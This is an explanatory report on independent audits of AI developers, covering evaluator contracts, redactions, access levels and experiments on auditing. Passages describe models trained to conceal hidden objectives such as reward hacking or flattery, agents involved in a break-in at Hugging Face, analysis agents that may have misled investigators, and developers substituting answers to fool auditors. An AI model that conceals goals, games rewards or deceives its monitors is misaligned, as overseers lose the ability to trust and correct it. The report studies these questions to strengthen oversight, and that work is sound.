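| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI's 2025 policy was to offer pay to every assessor | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Four months | Two public reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. |
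| Goodfire at OpenAI | As for Apollo Research | Models' internal workings during training | A continuing collaboration | Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers and will publish some findings. |
| METR at OpenAI | METR takes no money from AI companies | Model versions, outputs and monitoring records from one large training run | Two assessments planned | METR's general approach is to disclose redactions and their effect on its findings. |
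| Transluce at OpenAI | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, and selected internal tests and transcripts | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models. |

Evaluators can now tell the public about the restrictions they work under, a large improvement over OpenAI's 2025 contracts. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Readers can then give less weight to conclusions based on limited access.

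OpenAI still controls much of the process. It must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds, but a company could also use them to keep out a known critic. Transluce also cannot publish results about internal-only models, which is a more serious restriction. A developer's most capable model may be used internally for months before release, and some models are never released. If Transluce found that such a model deceived its testers, it would give the unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the public would have to trust the committee to act.

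Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects the company from gossip, but it also lets OpenAI delay or block publication of testimony without written records to support it.

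Evaluators also differ in how freely they can choose their questions. METR can set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within a training run they have both agreed on. Goodfire's work aims to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work. That may make the models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to an audit. Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but an evaluator that the company might one day buy has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

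### Business and personal ties

Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR mostly meets this standard. It is funded mainly by donations and refuses any made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. However, it accepts large amounts of free model access from the companies it assesses. If a company withdrew that access, METR would have to buy it or do less research, but it would not go bankrupt.

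Accenture is a harder case because it sells its clients help with using Claude, so a damaging report on Claude could hurt its own sales. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture, and Accenture planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. Stanciuc adds that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

Accenture hardly depends on Anthropic financially. Accenture's revenue was about $70 billion in the 2025 financial year, so even if it received Anthropic's whole $1 billion, the $200 million a year would be only about 0.3 percent of that revenue. But the team that does the evaluations may be much more dependent, because its members' jobs could rest on a single client. Checking only the whole firm's accounts would not reveal this. Anthropic argues that the money should come from a pool or from government, and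 pays Accenture directly because neither source exists yet.

People also move between auditors and AI companies. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research and later worked on alignment evaluations at OpenAI. Apollo Research had also carried out joint studies with OpenAI before its staff began to assess the company. Such ties are almost unavoidable in a small field, and they give evaluators knowledge they could hardly get elsewhere. But an evaluator who might later apply for a job at a company has a reason to soften criticism of it.

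### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026 is the best test so far of what such an arrangement can produce. METR studied how much AI had sped up Anthropic's own research. This matters because if models help to build better models, AI could advance too quickly for the people who are supposed to check it.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, computing use, headcount and use of AI. They took no payment. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it did not test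 them itself.

METR published its conclusion on 5 November. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by warning that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for them. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors speed up. METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

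METR's main public calculation uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. A sceptical reader could therefore conclude from the public evidence that Anthropic had sped up only slightly. METR also saw unpublished evidence and settled on a factor of about two, but outsiders cannot check whether that evidence justifies the figure. METR found that much of the unpublished evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way.

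According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is a serious argument, because a report meant to warn about rapid progress could itself speed up that progress. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell which consideration led to any particular redaction.

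METR was still able to disagree with the company. It published a second document on the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR could compare the public version of Anthropic's August report with the private one, which no outside critic could do. According to Brinsa, the public version put the speed-up in research at "not yet" a factor of two, while Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told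 readers more than "less than two". The public wording was technically correct, but someone who saw only that version could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

METR had published criticism of Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because other evidence had since appeared that the model could not automate research.

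The terms of a redaction right also don't determine how much a company will remove. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. The November assessment lost most of its key evidence even though its terms appear gentler, probably because the November team had seen far more secret material. A record of published reviews with nothing removed also proves little when the company holds a veto, because the public would never have seen a vetoed review.

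### What critics want and what evaluators get

Critics of the new programmes argue that the evaluators lack staff, authority and distance from the companies. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic amounted to roughly 28 person-weeks of work. That was enough to study one question about one company, but left little time to look for problems nobody had suspected.

Talking to staff is one way to find such problems. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of OpenAI's four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) explains that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, its evaluators must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Such an employee could not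 report a problem to Apollo in any detail without OpenAI's knowledge. Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, told the company's oversight bodies that their dismissal had left former colleagues afraid to work openly with outside organisations. They deny having gone beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. This is their side of a dispute in which they have an obvious interest. But whoever is right, staff who cannot tell which conversations could get them dismissed will probably say less to an evaluator.

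The evaluators' lack of authority may be the hardest problem to solve by agreement. OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets more access, and none of these evaluators can force a company to hand over a document or delay a release. An evaluator can refuse to sign a conclusion or leave in protest, but the company could then invite someone less demanding.

The argument for embedded evaluations is that, for now, outsiders would know much less without them. Illinois will not require audits of frontier developers until 2028. No outsider could have compared the two versions of Anthropic's report without being given access, and Apollo Research argues that testing finished models from outside cannot reveal faults that arise earlier in development. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators, and that evaluators can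 ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators, since nobody forced the company to invite them, but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Both judgments seem right. Voluntary access has produced findings that the companies would probably not have published themselves, and these findings are credible because they remained after the companies' review. A clean report from the same evaluators deserves less trust, because there may be a serious problem in a model, message or conversation that they never examined.

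### Possible remedies

Companies could pay into a common fund instead of paying their own auditors. There is a precedent in US accounting, where a levy on listed companies and brokers funds the board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. A basic fund for frontier AI need not be large. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit with moderate assurance would cost $1 million or more, so auditing each of the six companies in the White House accord once a year would cost at least $6 million annually.

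A fund stops companies from paying their auditors directly but doesn't determine who chooses the auditor. If each company could still pick any auditor and send the bill to the fund, lenient auditors would get more work. Donations, which support METR, avoid this problem but may not grow with the number of audits the law requires. They also give donors some influence over which risks receive attention.

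**A regulator could assign the auditor**, as the researchers did in Gujarat. This would suit hiring tools, which many firms can audit. It would be difficult for frontier models. With only three or four qualified organisations, some of which already work with the company, the outcome of a random draw would be largely predictable. The regulator could instead let the company choose the main auditor, then appoint a second one itself to repeat part of the work. Government appointment also carries risks, because an agency that buys a developer's products, or is in a dispute with it, may want a particular result.

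Regulators could also control dismissals without appointing the auditors. A US listed company that changes its accountant must announce it within days and disclose any recent disagreements. It must also file a letter in which the departing accountant states whether the company's account is correct. AI developers have no such duty, and METR's pilot earlier in 2026 let companies drop out without public notice. A similar rule would cost little and would discourage companies from dismissing critical auditors.

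**Rotation.** The factory study's finding about returning auditors supports changing auditors from time to time. The Digital Services Act limits the same auditing organisation to ten consecutive years, which is too long to matter when frontier AI is changing so quickly. But rotating whole organisations every year would lose much of what they had learned about a company's systems, and there are few replacements. Rotating individuals is a better compromise. US law requires the accounting firm partner in charge of a company's audit to step aside after five years. An AI evaluator could replace part of its embedded team every six months and keep the rest to pass on what they know.

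**Cooling-off periods** put time between auditing a company and doing other business with it. Under the Digital Services Act, an auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before the audit, and must promise not to do so for a year afterwards. A similar rule for Anthropic could disqualify Accenture, depending on how broadly a regulator interpreted "related". OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

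Cooling-off rules for individuals, such as a two-year ban on working for a developer after an assessment, would deter some good researchers from becoming evaluators, a real loss in a field this small. A narrower rule would forbid evaluators to discuss jobs with a company while assessing it and for some months afterwards, and would require them to disclose past employment there.

The repeat measurements in Gujarat are the closest model for overseeing auditors. Suppose a second team repeats one in five of an auditor's tests, chosen at random. If the auditor falsifies one result, there is a 20 percent chance that the second team will repeat that test. If the auditor falsifies ten, the chance that the team will repeat at least one of those tests rises to about 89 percent (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). Even rare checks can therefore deter habitual falsification, if the second team can reproduce the tests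 and someone punishes the auditors it catches. The checks are much less useful against an auditor who reports every result correctly but avoids the difficult tests. To detect this, an overseer has to read the audit plan and the working papers and ask what the auditor left out.

An overseer could also check redactions. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), endorses a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read METR's full report. A standing rule would work better than a subpoena for each dispute. The auditor would send an unredacted copy to a public body with secure premises and technical staff, and that body could order the company to restore anything it had removed without a good reason. Trade secrets would stay out of the public report, but the company would no longer make the final decision about what counts as one. For frontier developers,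 this change could start sooner than the others discussed here because it needs no additional auditors.

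## How much access an auditor needs

A public body that reviews redactions can only restore material that the auditor saw. Even a complete copy of a chatbot wouldn't show an auditor what its users ask it or which warnings its developers ignored. Yet arguments over what auditors may see usually concern the model, and whether outsiders may only send it questions or may also look inside it.

### Six kinds of access

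| Access | A question it can answer | A question it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Queries (black-box access) | Does a hiring tool score the same CV differently under a man's name and a woman's? | Is this the version that employers use? |
| Output probabilities | How close did the model come to giving the opposite answer? | What in the CV tipped the balance? |
| Model internals (white-box access) | Does the model's internal activity differ when it lies? | How many people has it misled? |
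| Training records | Had the model already seen the test questions? | How will it behave in situations unlike its training? |
| Usage logs | What share of last year's female applicants did the tool reject? | What would it have done under different instructions? |
| Documents and staff interviews | Who knew about a fault before release? | Are the staff right about what the model can do? |

The order is only a rough guide, because a company might offer interviews while refusing to share probabilities.

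Access to output probabilities mainly saves an auditor effort. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question 30 percent of the time. An auditor who estimates that rate by asking 100 times will typically be off by 4 or 5 percentage points, whereas one who can read the probability gets the exact figure from a single query. Access to the model's internals lets an auditor automate the search for inputs that make it misbehave, instead of trying them one by one.

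Training records help an auditor interpret a good result. In 2023 researchers were impressed that GPT-4 could draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams with code. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a public web forum has a collection of animals drawn in TikZ. Without the training data, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4 had worked out how to draw a unicorn or adapted a drawing in that data.

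The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels:

- **AL1:** black-box access and minimal information about the model
- **AL2:** grey-box access, meaning a limited view of internals such as output probabilities, and substantial information
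- **AL3:** white-box access, including the ability to retrain the model, and comprehensive information

These levels describe what an evaluator can see, while the AI Assurance Levels described earlier express how confident an auditor is. Charnock and colleagues treat time separately, because deep access is of little use to an evaluator who doesn't have time to learn how to use it. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

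### An experiment on access, queries and computing power

A company that refuses one kind of access could offer a substitute, such as more queries. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how well such substitutes make up for the missing access. They replaced the human auditor with a "probe", a small neural network trained for a single audit task. They varied how far into the audited model the probe had access, how many queries it had, and its size, which represented the auditor's computing power. They ran every combination 64 times with different random choices.

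| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the probe had to work out | The difference between the model's average predictions for two groups | Whether the developer had passed on the model's answer to some other query | Whether a reply was a lie |
| Audited models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
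| Access, from least to most | Prediction, raw score, then three hidden layers | Prediction, raw score, then three hidden layers | Reply text, word probabilities, then hidden layers at six depths |
| Number of queries | From 4 to 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | From 100 to 3,000 for each model |
| Size of probe | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
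| Measure | Mean absolute error | AUROC | AUROC |

Hidden layers are the stages of a model's calculation between input and output. The probes started at the layer nearest the output and moved back towards the input. Mean absolute error is the average size of the probe's mistakes. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen dishonest answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

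**Fairness gap.** The small classifiers made yes-or-no predictions about artificial cases. Each case was described by five numbers, one of which showed which of two groups the case belonged to. During training, the researchers rewarded some classifiers for treating the groups differently and penalised others for it, so their fairness gaps varied widely.

Deeper access to the classifier reduced the probe's error by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale where a gap of 1 means that everyone in one group passes and nobody in the other does. A larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters.

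Access mattered little because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which a black-box auditor can already see. The problem is having too few outputs. If half of each group passes and an auditor estimates the gap by counting passes, the estimate has a standard error of 50 percentage points with two people from each group, which falls to 10 points with 50 people from each. An auditor who inspects the model's internals learns more about how it judged those few people but not much about how it would judge everyone else.

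A developer who wants to hide bias could respond to an auditor's query about one applicant with the model's decision on another. Researchers simulated this by finding, for each query, a similar case in which the model made the opposite decision with about the same confidence.

Probes given only the verdict had an AUROC of about 0.50, which is chance level, regardless of their size or the number of queries. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. These gains raised the average to only about 0.69, so many of the probes remained unreliable even with the most access. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

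Access to the hidden layers was decisive here because the output alone doesn't show whether a "yes" was given for a different case. The first hidden layer is closest to the input, so it probably retains traces of the case the model actually judged, which don't match the case the auditor asked about.

The finding that access matters little for measuring fairness assumes that the answers the auditor receives are genuine. An auditor who is sure they are should negotiate for more queries. If the auditor suspects the company of substituting answers, they need to see inside the model or run it independently.

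The researchers used existing transcripts in which language models judged whether statements were true. Some models had been told to deceive, but the probe had no access to those instructions. A reply counted as a lie if a model told to deceive gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise judged correctly.

The hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by an average of 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More transcripts partly made up for a lack of access:

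| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Full access also helped more with some models than others, adding 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma, whose lies were already easier to detect from the text.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and the most transcripts, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one test, models lied under pressure by changing the answer they gave in neutral conditions, and the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts often made results on new kinds of lies slightly worse, perhaps because the probes learned features specific to the lies in the training data. A company could therefore show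 an auditor a lie detector that scores very well in tests but fails on the lies its model tells after deployment.

### What the experiment leaves open

The first two tasks used tiny models with artificial data. No one knows whether the same trade-offs apply to a commercial hiring tool, which may take in a whole CV. The lie-detection task used real language models, but its transcripts came from a benchmark rather than from customers' conversations.

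The researchers also trained the probes to estimate fairness gaps using 1,155 other classifiers whose true gaps they knew. An auditor usually has only one system and doesn't know its true gap. Some of the published comparisons show the best of the 64 runs, chosen by its results on the test data. An auditor who doesn't know the right answers couldn't make that choice.

In other ways, the experiment may understate what auditors can achieve. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that other methods might do better with the same resources. Their probes could not adapt to earlier answers and had no access to the model's weights. An auditor with the weights could run a suspicious query on a private copy of the model and compare the two answers, which would probably expose a substitution without any probe.

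All three tasks also began with a precise question. Auditors often have to find faults that nobody has described to them.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025 Marks and colleagues tested this kind of open-ended search. They trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means seeking a high score in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team with only black-box access failed.

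This result suggests that access helped, but four teams are too few to confirm it. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the black-box team. The teams may also have differed in skill. The result doesn't show whether the weights or the training data mattered more, which matters because companies might agree to share one and not the other.

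People can't play the game again once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the investigator. They trained each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit it. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

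The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat and in 58.0 percent with the best tool, which did not use the model's internals. With this tool, a second AI model wrote varied snippets of text, and the audited model continued them outside the usual chat format, where it may reveal things it has learned to hide in conversation.

Tools that inspected or altered the models' internals were less useful. They raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models that were easiest to audit, but did slightly worse than chat alone on models trained more heavily in concealment. One tool, which altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3 percent. With this tool, models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

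These results would only partly support a company that refused white-box access. The agent used a small model, and a more capable investigator might make better use of the same tools. The agent also had no access to training data, unlike the successful team in the 2025 game. The best black-box tool required more freedom than an ordinary chat window allows. Because nine of the ten guesses could be wrong without penalty, the success rates don't show how often an auditor would wrongly accuse a company of a fault.

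### Six days at OpenAI

The outside investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows that an auditor can see a great deal of evidence and still have little authority. Three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the terms of the investigation.

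The investigators agreed on seven questions with OpenAI. Six resembled questions METR had proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the benchmark its agents were attempting had contributed to their behaviour. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, how the company planned to prevent another one, how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern.

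OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their unedited reasoning, and nine of its researchers spoke to the investigators in some depth. But the investigators could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it limited what anyone could learn. Transcripts record only what the agents did. Finding out whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances requires new experiments, and that question was also outside the agreed scope.

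The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much larger one. The investigators checked the larger set by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the transcripts in which the agents had written them. They concluded that the agents in the larger set accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. Other auditors who depend on a company to select the evidence could use the same kind of check.

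Time was a more serious limit. Many transcripts were too long for a person to read, so the investigators relied heavily on agents to analyse them. These agents ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. METR found that they made errors and sometimes described bad behaviour too charitably, and it could not rule out that they had deliberately misled the investigators. With more time, the investigators could have read more of the evidence themselves or repeated the analysis with another company's model.

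OpenAI could also redact non-public information, and it allowed at most thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from the redactions noted in the report.

OpenAI cooperated, and METR praised it for sharing so much, but the investigators depended on that cooperation throughout. According to Goyal and colleagues, this was the only external investigation. The incident did not trigger California's reporting requirement for frontier developers, which is largely limited to events involving death, injury or catastrophic risk.

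### Why companies refuse

Giving auditors access can expose a developer's trade secrets. A model's weights can cost tens of millions of dollars or more to produce, and a competitor could copy its design or training methods. Even modest access can leak information. For example, researchers have used output probabilities to work out the size of a commercial model's hidden layers. Evaluators who work for several developers may also unintentionally pass ideas between them.

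*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven security risks of outside access: theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities, tampering, evasion of its safeguards, accidental leaks, stolen login details and access that continues after the work ends. The report was written for the British defence think tank RUSI with support from Google, one of the companies that would have to grant access, but the risks are plausible. Evaluators often need a version of the model without safeguards to find out how dangerous its abilities are, and a thief could use that version for an attack.

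Usage logs can contain medical questions, legal problems and other companies' secrets, and training data may include personal information. Users may not have agreed to let an auditor read any of it.

Companies can also have less respectable motives for refusing access. Bucknall and colleagues note that keeping training data secret can help a developer defend itself against copyright claims. A developer that hides which version of a model it is offering could give evaluators a better-behaved version than its customers get. Outsiders usually can't tell why a company refused, so it makes sense to ask whether a safer form of access would address its stated concern.

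### Secure rooms and remote access

Auditors can read sensitive documents in a supervised room at the company, using temporary accounts that record which files they open. Many industries already work this way. A company can also let auditors run approved analyses of the model on its servers and see the results without copying the weights.

Companies can often address privacy concerns by sharing less detail. To calculate an impact ratio, for example, an auditor needs to know how many men and women applied and how many of each passed, but not their names. The auditor could check the company's totals against a random sample of the original records in a secure room.

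These arrangements protect the company much better than they protect the audit. A company that hosts the test can usually watch it, and could train its next model to pass. For this reason, the organisers of the ARC-AGI reasoning test evaluated OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions rather than their fully private one. An auditor with remote access to a model's internals must also rely on the company's server to return genuine data. In the manipulation experiment, the developer lied about which case the model had judged, but the internals it returned were real. A developer that could also fabricate the internals would be harder to catch.

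Encryption and special hardware might eventually protect both the company and the auditor. In one demonstration of a "secure enclave", a sealed area of a computer chip, evaluators tested a model without seeing its weights or exposing their questions. But the method handled only benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluators. Charnock and colleagues think such tools need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them at scale. A neutral intermediary could run the tests sooner, if both sides agreed on one and the company gave up some control.

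### Staged access

Staged access gives auditors only what they need at each stage and withdraws it afterwards. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significantly more capable models, and AL3 for the largest advances or when a release decision depends on the result.

This would limit the exposure of secrets, but the developer may be the only one who knows whether an update is minor. The experiment by Goyal and colleagues also suggests that the right level of access depends on the audit question as well as the model's capability. An auditor may be able to measure a fairness gap in a very powerful model with black-box access and plenty of queries, but may need to see inside even a simple model to detect substituted answers. A better rule would start at the level the question requires and let the auditor demand more if the evidence is inconsistent. Someone other than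 the company would need to settle disputes over these demands, or the auditor could be kept at the starting level indefinitely.

### Legal protection for researchers

Uninvited auditors often need protection more than privileged access. A company's terms of use may forbid the tests that would expose a fault, such as trying to provoke harmful answers or creating accounts for fictitious people. In 2021 Facebook cited users' privacy when it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers' browsers.

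A legal safe harbour would let researchers work within agreed limits without being punished for breaking a company's usual terms. Companies can promise this voluntarily, but they can also withdraw the promise. A law could protect researchers even from companies that promise nothing. Bucknall and colleagues warn that companies may want to monitor the research to check that it stays within the limits, which would again reveal the tests.

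A safe harbour also doesn't give researchers any new data. They could use it to measure how a chatbot treats different users, but they would still lack the logs needed to work out how often real people are affected.

### The right to data under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act goes further by giving some researchers a right to data from the large platforms and search engines it covers. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the Act on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). The Commission did so because ChatGPT answers users' queries partly by searching the web, according to Euronews's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026).

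Article 40 of the Act has separate routes for access to public and non-public data. The non-public route is more promising for audits because it could provide records of how a platform profiles its users or flags harmful content. Researchers have also asked for the results of the experiments that platforms constantly run on their users.

The EU's Digital Services Act sets strict conditions for access to platforms' non-public data. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) lists them in its summary of a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. Applicants must work at an academic institution, have no commercial interests and study a "systemic" risk to the EU, such as harm to elections or to children. They need detailed plans for protecting the data and must apply separately for each platform. A regulator in the country where the platform is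 based, usually Ireland, makes the final decision.

By mid-September 2026, regulators had approved no applications for non-public data. Platforms argued that the data were too sensitive for researchers to handle, although Weller pointed out that they regularly sell such data to customers. Applicants also have to guess what to ask for, because the data catalogues that platforms must publish are still superficial.

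Access to public data has also been uneven, since platforms disagree about what counts as public and do not always respond to researchers. In July the European Commission accepted the social network X's plan to meet its duties on transparency and researcher access, and gave it six months to carry out the plan, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

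The Act's main advantage over the other arrangements is that a regulator, not the company, decides who gets non-public data. But the right doesn't cover most hiring tools or hospital software, and commercial auditors can't use it to get non-public data. It is also unclear whether a researcher could use it to examine the internals of the model behind ChatGPT, as opposed to records of how people use the service.

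## Finding out whether the audited system has changed

However much access an auditor gets, the evidence describes the system only as it was when the auditor collected it, but people rely on the result for longer. New York, for example, lets employers use a hiring tool for a year after its bias audit. If the tool changes during that year, the employer and applicants may not notice that the audit report describes an earlier version.

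An audited system can easily change when the company that uses it does not run the model inside it. Many products send each request to a language model run by a provider such as OpenAI or Google. The request specifies a model name, and the provider decides which model runs under that name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as any change that affects a deployed system's behaviour and that the provider has not publicly tied to a named version and date.

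### What can change behind one name

A product can keep its name while any of these parts changes:

- The weights. A provider can retrain the model, replace it, or store its weights less precisely to save money. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months.
- The system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before it reads a request. In 2025 the version of Grok on X ran on altered instructions on three occasions. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the other.
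- Filters, which block or replace some requests and answers.
- Routing, which decides which model or server handles a request. Anthropic's infrastructure faults of 2025 affected 16 percent of requests to one Claude model at their peak, and went undetected for weeks, according to Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*.
- Retrieval, meaning the documents a system looks up before it answers. A hiring tool could start comparing applicants with a new set of job descriptions.
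- Tools, such as web search. The same hiring tool could gain permission to look applicants up online.

An audit of a model bought from one company may not describe the same model bought from another. For example, Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, and OpenAI's own service does not have that filter. Abraham and Bucknall point out that current rules mostly concern the model's weights, although many changes happen in the parts of the system around them.

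### One audit repeated over 13 months

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, repeated the same audit three times to see how long its result stayed true. Each model played an investor who read a pitch for a new company and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how many euros. The founders' names and pronouns signalled their gender and one of six origins (White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish or Roma). Half of the founders had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the rest less prestigious universities in the same three countries.

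These features gave 216 different founders, and each model judged each founder 25 times, which took 5,400 calls. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026 on models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral, and added Anthropic from the second audit onwards. In October 2026 each model also judged five other pitches. The total was 248,400 calls.

A year later, only one of the four original models was still available through the same service under its old name. The table gives the average amount by which each model favoured founders from elite universities, counting a refusal to invest as zero.

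| Original model | What happened to it | Gap in September 2025 | Successor's gap in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | Still available, but OpenAI will shut it down on 14 January 2027 | €16,950 | €24,987 |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google shut it down on 1 June 2026 | €32,141 | €21,051 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | The hosting company Together AI withdrew it on 14 May 2026 from the service Facchini had used | €31,421 | €75,055 |
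| Mistral Large 2411 | Mistral retired it on 31 May 2026 | €24,084 | €19,691 |

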